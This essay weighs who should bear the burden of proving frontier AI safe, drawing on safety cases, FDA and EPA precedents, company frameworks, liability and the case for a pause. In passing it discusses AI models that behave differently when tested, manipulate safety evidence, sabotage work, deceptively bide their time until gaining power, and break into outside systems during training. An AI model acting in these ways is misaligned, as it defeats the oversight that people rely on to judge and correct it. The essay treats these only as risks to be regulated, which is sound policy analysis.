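A stricter proposal would apply before a model exists. *Taking control* (Miotti 2025), a set of recommendations dating from Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computation unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety. Examples include evidence that the model cannot autonomously deceive people, that the developer knows every fact the model has learned, and that getting around the model's safeguards costs more than $100,000. Testers could check the last by offering a reward for getting around the safeguards. Nobody knows how to meet the other two, and Miotti concedes that AI experts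 "do not know how to show affirmative safety".

Miotti would also set a higher threshold, initially 10²⁴ operations, above which only an international consortium could train a model, whatever evidence of safety a company offered. Frontier models already use more than ten times that amount, so proving safety would only let a company train much smaller models.

Both papers cite American nuclear regulation as a precedent, but Miotti's *Taking control* misdescribes it. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the regulator's goal is to keep the risk from a reactor below 0.1% of the risks that people nearby already face from other causes. About two Americans in 1,000 die of cancer each year, so for cancer the goal is roughly two deaths per million people per year. *Taking control* says instead that the developer must show a less than 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for people nearby.

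Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that AI developers should have to prove their activities safe. They base this on the precautionary principle, which they read as obliging states to act before the danger is certain. They also cite a 1995 dissent by Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, in a case about French nuclear tests. He reasoned that the party threatening irreversible damage should have to prove the activity safe, because that party may hold most of the information about it.

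Environmental law has precedents for making developers prove safety. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 recommends against activities whose potential harms people do not fully understand. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that the dumping would be harmless. But in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under their treaty. Druzin and colleagues accept that their reading does not yet have enough international support.

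The precautionary principle also has a weaker reading, which permits states to act but doesn't oblige them to. This may be enough for a government that already wants to regulate. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has held that a country may base health measures on a respected minority opinion among scientists, so a government that required foreign AI companies to prove safety would have a defence if their home countries complained.

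Weeramantry's reasoning is persuasive for test results, training records and incident reports, which developers have and regulators do not. It is less persuasive for the probability of a catastrophe, which developers do not know either. The argument therefore justifies making developers run the tests and hand over the results, but it does not settle how strict the standard should be. Druzin and his co-authors want regulators to keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential harms, which at present would exclude every frontier model.

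### What goes into a safety case

A developer with the burden of proof can present its evidence in a safety case, as companies do in industries such as nuclear power and rail. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and sketches an example for a language model.

- The scope states which system the case covers and in what conditions. In the example, anyone with a free account can use the model through the developer's servers, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also allows for about a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and what tools they give it. After that, the developer needs a new case.
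- The objective defines "safe enough". The example requires a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- The argument explains why the evidence shows that the model meets the objective. In the example, the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, because it stays below a list of dangerous abilities.
- The evidence includes test results, reports from outside testers, the expert consultation behind the list of abilities, and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release.

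Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe, and the developer must persuade them otherwise. They check whether the steps of the developer's argument imply the conclusion and whether the evidence supports each step. They may also repeat some of the tests.

Buhl and her co-authors offer the example only as an illustration, but it also shows how far the evidence can fall short of the objective. If we use the earlier figures of a 1% chance of a serious flaw and a 5% yearly risk if there is one, a possible gap in the list of dangerous abilities alone adds 5,000 times the risk the objective allows. The safety case lets a reviewer see which step of the argument depends on a guess, though it does not remove the problem of verification.

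An argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe also stops working as models improve. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes three other arguments. A developer could argue that control measures would prevent a capable model from causing a catastrophe, that the model is trustworthy and would not cause one even if it could, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe and people have good reason to defer to them. Developers will have to rely on these arguments for the most dangerous models, but Buhl and colleagues warn that researchers have no well-established methods for supporting any of them, because a model may change its behaviour to pass a test.

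Before arguing that a system is safe, engineers have to define it. According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), they draw a boundary around everything the designer is responsible for and specify the conditions in which the system will operate. They usually consider harm from the intended use, not from attackers. Long, a doctoral student who works with safety engineers at the University of York, argues that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. For example, an AI agent that writes and runs software on other people's computers keeps changing what belongs inside the boundary. Deliberate misuse is also one of the main dangers of advanced AI.

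### Who judges the argument

The developer writes the safety case, someone independent reviews it, and a board or a regulator makes the decision. In some industries the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. British nuclear inspectors, for instance, can refuse a licence if they find the case unconvincing.

Independent review does not help much if everyone involved already believes the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people responsible were supposed to prove that the Nimrod was safe, but they had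 assumed it was, because it had flown for 30 years.

Buhl and her co-authors acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. They still prefer safety cases to detailed rules for frontier AI because the technology changes quickly, developers know more about it than regulators do, and there are few enough developers for a regulator to review each case closely. But approval depends on the reviewer's judgement, which is hard for outsiders to check and makes it easier for companies to seek favours. Buhl and her co-authors suggest that regulators learn from safety cases for frontier models and turn the best practices into fixed rules for later models of similar ability.

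No government body in Britain currently does this job for frontier AI, although the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the most experienced public evaluators. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It wants to help the industry develop good practice, which could later inform formal standards.

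### Drug approval, where trials can test the claim

Drug approval is the best-known case in which shifting the burden of proof to companies works. Under a 1938 law, an American company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and could sell a new drug if the agency did not object within a set time. The company had to address the drug's safety but not whether it worked. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Since then, companies have needed the FDA's approval and have had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies.

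The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs first sold between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged about 2,200 of some 3,400 products effective and more than 1,000 ineffective. Companies had been selling the ineffective ones for years because nobody had required proof that they worked.

The standard is strict, but companies can meet it, so it is not a ban. A company gives the drug to one group of patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to another, and compares the results. It starts with a few dozen people so that an unexpected danger would harm few. If 3,000 patients take the drug and none has a particular side effect, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about one patient in 1,000 will have it.

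Trials can still miss rare or delayed harms. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on sale, when a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, with the difference appearing after about 18 months of use. The burden of proof also delays some drugs and prevents others from ever being sold. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market, although critics replied that the decline had begun earlier.

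Developers can run trials of this kind on parts of their safety case. For example, they can give some beginners an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets in a biology laboratory. But they cannot run a trial whose outcome is a global catastrophe, or collect 30,000 independent years of experience the way a drug company recruits 3,000 patients. A law that applied the FDA's standard to the risk of catastrophe would demand evidence that no developer can produce.

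### Nuclear waste, where nobody can run the trial

The EPA faced a claim of this sort when it wrote a standard for burying nuclear waste in 1985. The rule, 40 CFR 191.13, covers the first 10,000 years after disposal. The probability that radioactive releases exceed a set amount must be below one in 10, and the probability that they exceed ten times that amount must be below one in 1,000. Spread evenly over the period, one in 1,000 is one in ten million per year. This is a thousand times stricter than a limit of one in ten thousand per year, although the harm is far smaller than an AI catastrophe. The EPA based the set amount on about 1,000 deaths over 10,000 years from a very large repository.

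The EPA wrote into the rule that proof of a repository's future performance is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". The applicant must still show that the repository will comply with a numerical limit, but the agency accepts a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, based on the record before it, instead of proof.

The Department of Energy met this standard for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a salt bed in New Mexico. Its analysts listed events that might release the waste. The most important was future drilling for oil and gas by people who do not know the waste is there. The analysts ran their models many times with different assumptions to estimate the probability of releases of each size. The EPA certified the repository in 1998 and reviews the certification every five years.

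Because these calculations were so uncertain, the EPA added requirements that apply whatever the estimated risk. The site must have several kinds of barrier, both natural and engineered. The operator must monitor the site after disposal, and the analysis may not assume that guards will keep people away for more than 100 years. Most of the waste must also remain removable for a reasonable time after disposal.

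These extra requirements may be the most useful part for AI. A regulator could accept a reasonable expectation of safety only from a developer with several independent safeguards, continuous monitoring and a tested way to withdraw the model. It could also make each approval expire after a few months. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that define the model, would have trouble meeting such a rule because it cannot recall the copies.

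Even a well-studied repository can have accidents its operators did not expect. In 2014 a drum of waste burst in the New Mexico plant because workers elsewhere had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the contents. The plant closed for almost three years. The accident did not breach the 10,000-year standard, but it came from a mundane mistake in handling the waste, while the long-term analysis had dealt mostly with distant events.

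"Reasonable expectation" also depends on having a good record to reason from. The salt formed about 250 million years ago, and geologists can study what has happened to it since. A frontier model may be a few months old and, unlike the salt, may recognise a test and behave differently. If a regulator adopted the EPA's wording without comparable evidence, it would probably end up with a weak standard that looked credible.

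### Anthropic's "strong argument"

AI companies have begun to write rules like these for themselves. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety once their models pass certain capability thresholds. For instance, if a developer's AI systems could plausibly sabotage important work, the developer should make a strong argument that the systems will not do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

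At first, this argument may rely mainly on the models' limited abilities. As models improve, Anthropic expects developers to need monitoring, code review and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence at that stage, although good evidence would also be hardest to get then.

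Anthropic does not define "strong", and it acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must submit arguments and which arguments are adequate. But Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone.

Anthropic makes binding commitments for two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development until it has a strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument, it will match their level of risk reduction, delaying if necessary. Neither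 commitment applies in a close race against a careless competitor, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that sets out the main threats, the test results, the safeguards and the company's view of the remaining risk. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The assessment needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk.

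Anthropic must get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model above the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but cannot block a model. They get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the company may have made its decision before they respond. Anthropic therefore has the burden of proof under its own policy, but its executives also judge whether the company has met it.

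METR's October 2026 review of one section of an Anthropic Risk Report shows how much the choice of standard matters. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". On these findings, Anthropic would meet a standard that required it to show that low risk was more likely than not, but would fail one that required it to rule out a high risk with confidence. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, it could not have used the review to justify stopping anything.

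METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, which reduces the value of its agreement. Suppose METR would agree with Anthropic 90% of the time if the risk were low, and 60% of the time if it were high. A regulator who thought the two equally likely before reading METR's review should then be only 60% confident that the risk is low. These percentages are invented, but a regulator who relies on outside reviewers needs some idea of how often they would miss a real danger.

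### OpenAI and safety cases for training

OpenAI would apply the burden of proof earlier, while a model is still in training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new abilities bring unexpected complexity.

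It makes sense to start requiring proof of safety during training, because in the summer's incidents models broke into outside systems before their developers had released them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage.

OpenAI still decides for itself whether its safeguards are adequate. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises such wording as circular. Its author searched the literature for what a developer should have to show before resuming work on a dangerous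 model, and mostly found that the risk must be "acceptable". The main exception was security against model theft, for which the research organisation RAND has defined five levels.

### Would safety cases become a formality?

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) opposes a system in which outside auditors review each model before deployment and can halt development if the safety case does not convince them. One of its objections is that deployment is the wrong time to check. Thieves could steal research from a company with poor security even if the company deploys nothing, and a regulator who waits until a model is almost too dangerous may be unable to stop development in time. OpenAI's plan to require documentation during training would partly meet this objection.

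Westover's other main objection, which is more serious, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies and governments pressed them to let development continue. Westover expects the result to be "safetywashing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on as dangerously as before but with a stamp of approval.

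In the earlier table's terms, Westover predicts that pressure would turn a strict standard into a weak one. This seems likely if the law requires only a "convincing" argument. Auditors would find it harder to give way if the law also listed conditions they can check, like the EPA's requirements for separate barriers and recoverable waste, and required auditors to publish their reasons. Meeting those conditions would still not show that the risk of catastrophe is below one in ten thousand. If the law requires auditors to reach that conclusion, an honest auditor has to refuse every model whose safety is in real doubt.

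### Liability instead of approval

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argues for disciplining developers through liability instead of requiring official approval. A company could release a model without permission but would have to pay for any harm it caused. Courts would deal with harm after it happened, so nobody would have to estimate the risk for a regulator. The company, which knows its model best, would decide which precautions were worth their cost. Small developers would also avoid the expense of an approval process, which large rivals can afford more easily.

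Liability works well for many ordinary harms, such as when a faulty AI product loses a customer's data. But as the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984, companies still take too little care if they cannot pay for the harm they might cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit.

The largest AI harms meet the first condition by a wide margin. At $10 million per death, a catastrophe that kills 10 million people does $100 trillion of damage. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay only 1% of that before going bankrupt. The safeguard in the earlier ALARP example costs $200 million and has a benefit of $5 billion, but it would save this developer only $50 million in expected damages, so a developer that cared only about liability would not buy it. If humans went extinct, there would be no plaintiffs or courts to hold the developer liable.

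Compulsory insurance can raise the amount available, but not by nearly enough. American nuclear operators must join a scheme that covers about $16 billion per accident, less than a five-thousandth of the damage in this example. An insurer would also need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe to set the premium.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make developers pay for such risks in advance. If a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If the accident had a one in ten thousand chance of becoming the $100 trillion catastrophe, the court would add $10 billion. If the chance was one in ten million, it would add $10 million. The court, like the regulator, would therefore have to estimate a probability it could not verify, though it would have some evidence from the accident.

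Liability also usually leaves the burden of proof with the victims, who have to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability they don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove the cause, which could be difficult if an AI system was one of several things that went wrong. Buhl and her co-authors suggest that after an accident, regulators could use the safety case to check whether the developer had been negligent in releasing the model. A developer would then have a reason to write an honest safety case even if nobody had to approve it, provided the harm was small enough for the company to survive the lawsuit.

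## The argument that undemonstrated safety is a reason to stop

If neither safety cases nor liability can show that a frontier model is safe enough, one response is to stop building more capable ones. The argument for stopping has five steps.

1. No one may impose more than a certain risk of catastrophe on other people.
2. Developing more capable frontier models may exceed that limit.
3. No one can show that it does not.
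4. No one could undo the catastrophe if it happened.
5. So development should stop until someone can show that the risk is within the limit.

Critics reject different steps. Some deny step 1 because they think the acceptable risk depends on what people stand to gain. Developers who think their models are far too weak to cause a catastrophe deny step 2. Computer scientists who hope to build AI from components with proven properties think step 3 could stop being true. People who expect AI accidents to start small, leaving time to learn from them, deny step 4 or doubt that it matters.

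Someone could also accept steps 1 to 4 and reject the conclusion. Together the steps imply only that development might break a rule, and people do many things that might break a rule. The argument needs a further principle about how to act under that uncertainty, and its supporters usually rely on the precautionary principle.

### Precaution and irreversible harm

The best-known version of this argument is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Druzin and colleagues extend this to human extinction. They argue that the right to life in human rights law also obliges states to regulate AI, even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is.

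A duty to regulate is weaker than a duty to stop. The Rio wording only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. Step 5 requires a stronger principle, that a dangerous activity must wait until someone shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a principle, applied consistently, forbids everything. A ban can also cause serious harm that nobody can rule out, so the principle would prohibit both the activity and the ban.

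The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids this problem by reserving strong precaution for a narrow class of cases. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities, face an outcome they could not accept, and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option already gives them. Frontier AI plausibly meets the first two conditions. It is much more doubtful that it meets the third, because the gains could include a cure for cancer, which people with the disease would care about a great deal.

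### The case its supporters make

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström, a mathematician, thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason to hold back when deciding whether to release a more capable model. He grants that the model could do far more good than saving five minutes. But eight billion lives are at stake, nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, and the company head, unlike the driver, has not asked the people at risk.

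Häggström puts the current risk of extinction at 10% or more. He accepts that others may dispute this, but says that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that tests can show this, partly because testing is a kind of release. To find out whether a model can manipulate people, testers have to interact with it, and it may be able to manipulate them.

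He compares the release of GPT-4 in 2023 with the first nuclear explosion in 1945. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found it very unlikely, but their report called further work "highly desirable". OpenAI's report on GPT-4 concluded that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources on its own, and that further research was needed. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists. Their report is dated 1946, a year after the test, and they could calculate the energy that such a reaction would lose, while AI developers have no comparable theory.

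*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had written about their own risks in their safety frameworks by early 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), published it in a series whose papers represent only their authors' views. None of the frameworks stated how much risk would remain after safeguards, or how much the company would accept.

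Collman and colleagues mainly object that the frameworks covered the dangers the companies had thought of and implicitly treated the rest as negligible. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat that posed a substantial risk, but in the same document it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a company that understands a risk poorly should give a wide estimate of it rather than leave it out. Several frameworks also used a test score as an upper limit on what a model could do, when it is only a lower limit.

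Some of these details are out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced the versions that the paper criticised. Anthropic also now publishes its view of the remaining risk, but it uses words such as "very low" instead of a probability. The paper's criticism of missing numbers still holds.

The paper asks each company to estimate the total risk, including from dangers it has not identified, and then either to "deem it unwise to proceed and actually stop" or to say why continuing is worth it. It does not say that every developer without a proof of safety must stop. The paper does expect an honest estimate to favour stopping, because it holds that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence. The five-step argument does not depend on that view and is meant to persuade people who have no idea how high the risk is.

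### Not yet, or never?

Step 3 could mean that no one can show safety yet, or that no one ever will. If no one ever will, step 5 amounts to a permanent ban.

Several arguments that AI safety can never be verified come from the theory of computation. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain the basic idea in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Suppose a checker could read any program and correctly say whether it would always behave well. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, misbehaves if the checker calls it safe, and behaves well if the checker calls it unsafe. The checker would be wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

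In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends this to AI that rewrites itself. Even if someone has certified the current version, no general method can determine whether the next will stay safe. A supervising AI does not help, because a supervisor able to check a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs checking. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow systems, which have stopped changing in any important way, can have a lasting certificate of safety.

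These theorems are sound, but they prove less than a supporter of "never" needs, because they only rule out a method that works for every possible program. A regulator can refuse most programs, and needs a method that works only for the few models companies want to release. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) illustrates the difference with a gatekeeper who must decide which programs may run under the rule that they never open a safe. One program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. To clear it, the gatekeeper would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem. But when Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs, he found that such difficulties were rare and arose mainly in programs designed to cause them. The gatekeeper can still keep a list of programs it has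 proved safe.

Melo and colleagues propose building AI that belongs on such a list by using only components with proven properties. They also suggest a filter that checks each output and replaces any harmful one with a harmless default. The filter works only if someone can write a program that recognises every harmful output, which may be as hard as the original problem. Checking every input in advance is infeasible, because a prompt of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, could take more than 10³⁰⁰ forms.

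The philosopher Marcus Arvan also concludes "never," but for a different reason, in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. A model that always tells the truth and one that will do so only until it gains power over humanity would give identical answers in every test before then. Endlessly many goals fit the same results, so researchers cannot use tests to determine which one a model has learned.

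This argument would be decisive if behaviour were the only evidence. Experience alone cannot rule out that a bridge will collapse next week either, but engineers trust bridges because they understand how bridges work. With comparable knowledge of a model's internals, researchers could in principle tell an honest model from a deceptive one that is biding its time. They do not have that knowledge, which supports waiting until they do. Arvan does not conclude that development must stop. He would control AI as societies control people, through policing and incentives.

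*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that safe behaviour is impossible to find, check, learn or store, and that training makes the problem worse. But the theorems about checking programs concern whether a system will ever misbehave, whereas a limit of one in ten thousand per year allows a small chance that it will. The shortage of evidence for meeting that limit is a practical problem, and the argument for stopping requires only that a system has not yet been shown to meet it.

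### Airliners fly with unverified software

One objection is that the same argument would have justified stopping air travel, which would have been absurd. Nobody verified that flight software met aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

The two cases differ in what happens if the hopeful assumption is wrong. Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, and their software causes crashes at a thousand times the target rate. There would be about 15 crashes a year. Hundreds or thousands of people would die, but regulators would ground the aircraft within months, as they grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash, and engineers would look for the fault.

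Suppose an AI model's yearly chance of causing human extinction is 10%, a thousand times the limit of one in ten thousand. The model would more likely than not go six years without a catastrophe, and after the first one nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Collman and colleagues make the same point by comparing AI with cars. People drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt existed, and many died as a result, but no car crash could end civilisation.

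This reply is weaker for smaller catastrophes. If an AI-assisted epidemic killed 10 million people, those deaths could not be reversed, but the survivors could change the rules. Smaller accidents may also give warning, as the hacking incidents of 2026 did, though a model that hides its aims might give none.

The Brookhaven particle collider is a harder case for supporters than aviation. Its safety argument contained a flaw for five years, and the feared outcome was the destruction of the Earth. Read strictly, the five steps would have required the collider to close. Supporters can fairly answer that physicists had no good reason to expect a disaster, whereas the leaders of several AI companies have warned of extinction. But then step 2 requires more than a mere possibility of catastrophe; it requires a credible account of how the catastrophe would happen.

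### Unverified does not mean unsafe

A safe model can fail verification, and the lack of proof is not evidence of danger if developers of safe and dangerous models are equally unable to prove safety. It counts against a developer only if the developer could easily have produced the evidence had the model been safe, for example if the company refused to run a cheap and informative test.

Ignorance can still raise the expected risk, which is the average of its possible values, weighted by likelihood, when values many times higher than the best guess remain possible. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be one in ten million, one in 100,000 or one in 1,000. The middle value is a tenth of the limit, but the average is about 3.4 in 10,000, more than three times the limit. Almost all of that average comes from the highest value. If the analyst instead thought the risk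 was equally likely to be zero, one in 100,000 or two in 100,000, the average would be one in 100,000, the same as the middle value.

Even a slight suspicion of high risk can be enough to exceed a strict limit. Someone who sees a 1% chance that the yearly risk is 1%, and is sure that it is otherwise zero, puts the overall yearly risk at one in ten thousand. To stay below a limit of one in ten thousand, they must be more than 99% sure that the risk is not as high as 1%. METR was nowhere near that sure when it reviewed Anthropic's report, although its best guess was that the risk was low.

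Critics can reply that the high values are guesses too. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the opacity of AI models makes it hard to find definitive evidence that the dangers exist on a large scale, or to know how dangerous the models are. Anyone who thinks there is less than one chance in a thousand that the yearly risk is as high as 1% can accept the whole calculation and still be comfortable with the result.

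### What stopping would cost

The most serious objection is that stopping would also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that more capable AI might help to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing AI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on extinction risks, starts with a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

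(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be about 33%.

Step 5 asks developers to wait, though, and waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, which ignores discounting and changes in the quality of life, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

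(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at about 0.07%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula says to launch once the risk is about 19%. If research halves the risk each year, it is worth waiting until the risk is about 3%.

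The model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. Using 0.8% lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6%, which is still hundreds of times higher than a limit of one in ten thousand.

Häggström replied in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom ignores what people want. He expects that most people, if asked, would refuse even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. When a reader raised similar concerns under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom answered that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, but that it may be one part of a sound view and so is worth studying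 separately. His paper recommends no particular policy.

The weight given to future generations makes an enormous difference. The table below assumes, in favour of haste, that superintelligence would immediately end all other deaths. It uses an estimate of 10 quadrillion future people, which Häggström cites from Bostrom's earlier work as conservative.

| Who counts | Expected cost of a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify it |
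|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive today | 62 million lives | 0.8 percentage points |
| Future people as well | 62 million lives | About 6 in a billion |
| Future people as well, if other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction that AI would remove | 10 trillion lives | 0.1 percentage points |

Counting future people seems to justify almost any delay only if other dangers are ignored. Humanity might destroy itself in some other way while it waits, so a long delay also puts the future at risk. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares these dangers with the risk from AI, and Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. If other dangers carry the 0.1% annual risk in the table, and research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%.

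Nobody can verify the inputs to these calculations either. Stopping passes every test in the table if a year's delay would cut the risk by two percentage points, but fails them all if the delay would achieve nothing. The harm from a delay is just as uncertain, since superintelligence might take decades to cure ageing, or never manage it.

A halt could also preserve some of AI's benefits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a long moratorium that would still allow narrow AI systems for biology and medicine. If those systems produced effective treatments for ageing, even Bostrom's model could favour a much longer wait. A halt might backfire, for instance by moving development to less careful countries. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium serves a state's own interest if losing control of AI would be harmful enough.

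### Is the limit arbitrary?

No calculation shows that one in ten thousand is the right limit. Häggström works out that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, but he is unwilling to condemn a technology on that basis alone. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms leads to strange conclusions, since even crossing a street carries some minute chance of setting off a global disaster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI because he thinks AI might save humanity from other threats. He calls this personal limit the "Faust parameter", a term Häggström borrows.

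The argument does not depend on the exact figure. Verifying the limit from experience would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe if the limit were ten times looser, and about 300 years if it were a hundred times looser, so step 3 still holds in both cases. Loosening the limit also soon becomes hard to defend, because a yearly risk of one in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century, one in 1,000 to about 10%, and one in 100 to about 63%.

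Step 2 is more sensitive to the choice of limit. The analyst with three equally likely values had an expected risk of 3.4 in 10,000, which exceeds the original limit of 1 in 10,000 but would satisfy a limit of 1 in 1,000. Loosening the limit tenfold therefore removes much of that analyst's reason to stop, even though nobody can verify the looser limit either. Someone who shares Häggström's estimate would want to stop under any of these limits.

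Regulators who limit the risk from each model also need to limit the total risk. If each new model carried a 2% risk of extinction, and the risks were independent, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases. Several companies now release models every few months.

### Consent and fairness

Part of the case for stopping doesn't depend on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. A taxi driver should ask his passengers before jumping a gap in a bridge, even if the chance of a crash is 0.1% rather than 1%, because their lives are not his to gamble with. This argument requires only that the risk be more than trivial. The case also rests on fairness, because a few companies would collect much of the profit while everyone would share the risk, including people in countries with no say over those companies.

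Asking everyone for consent is impossible in practice, and if each person had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent. Häggström asks only for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Miotti cites polls from 2023 in which 82% of respondents preferred slowing AI development. But the polls covered only Britain and the United States, and campaign groups published them. It is also easier to agree that AI should slow down than to agree to give up a particular medicine.

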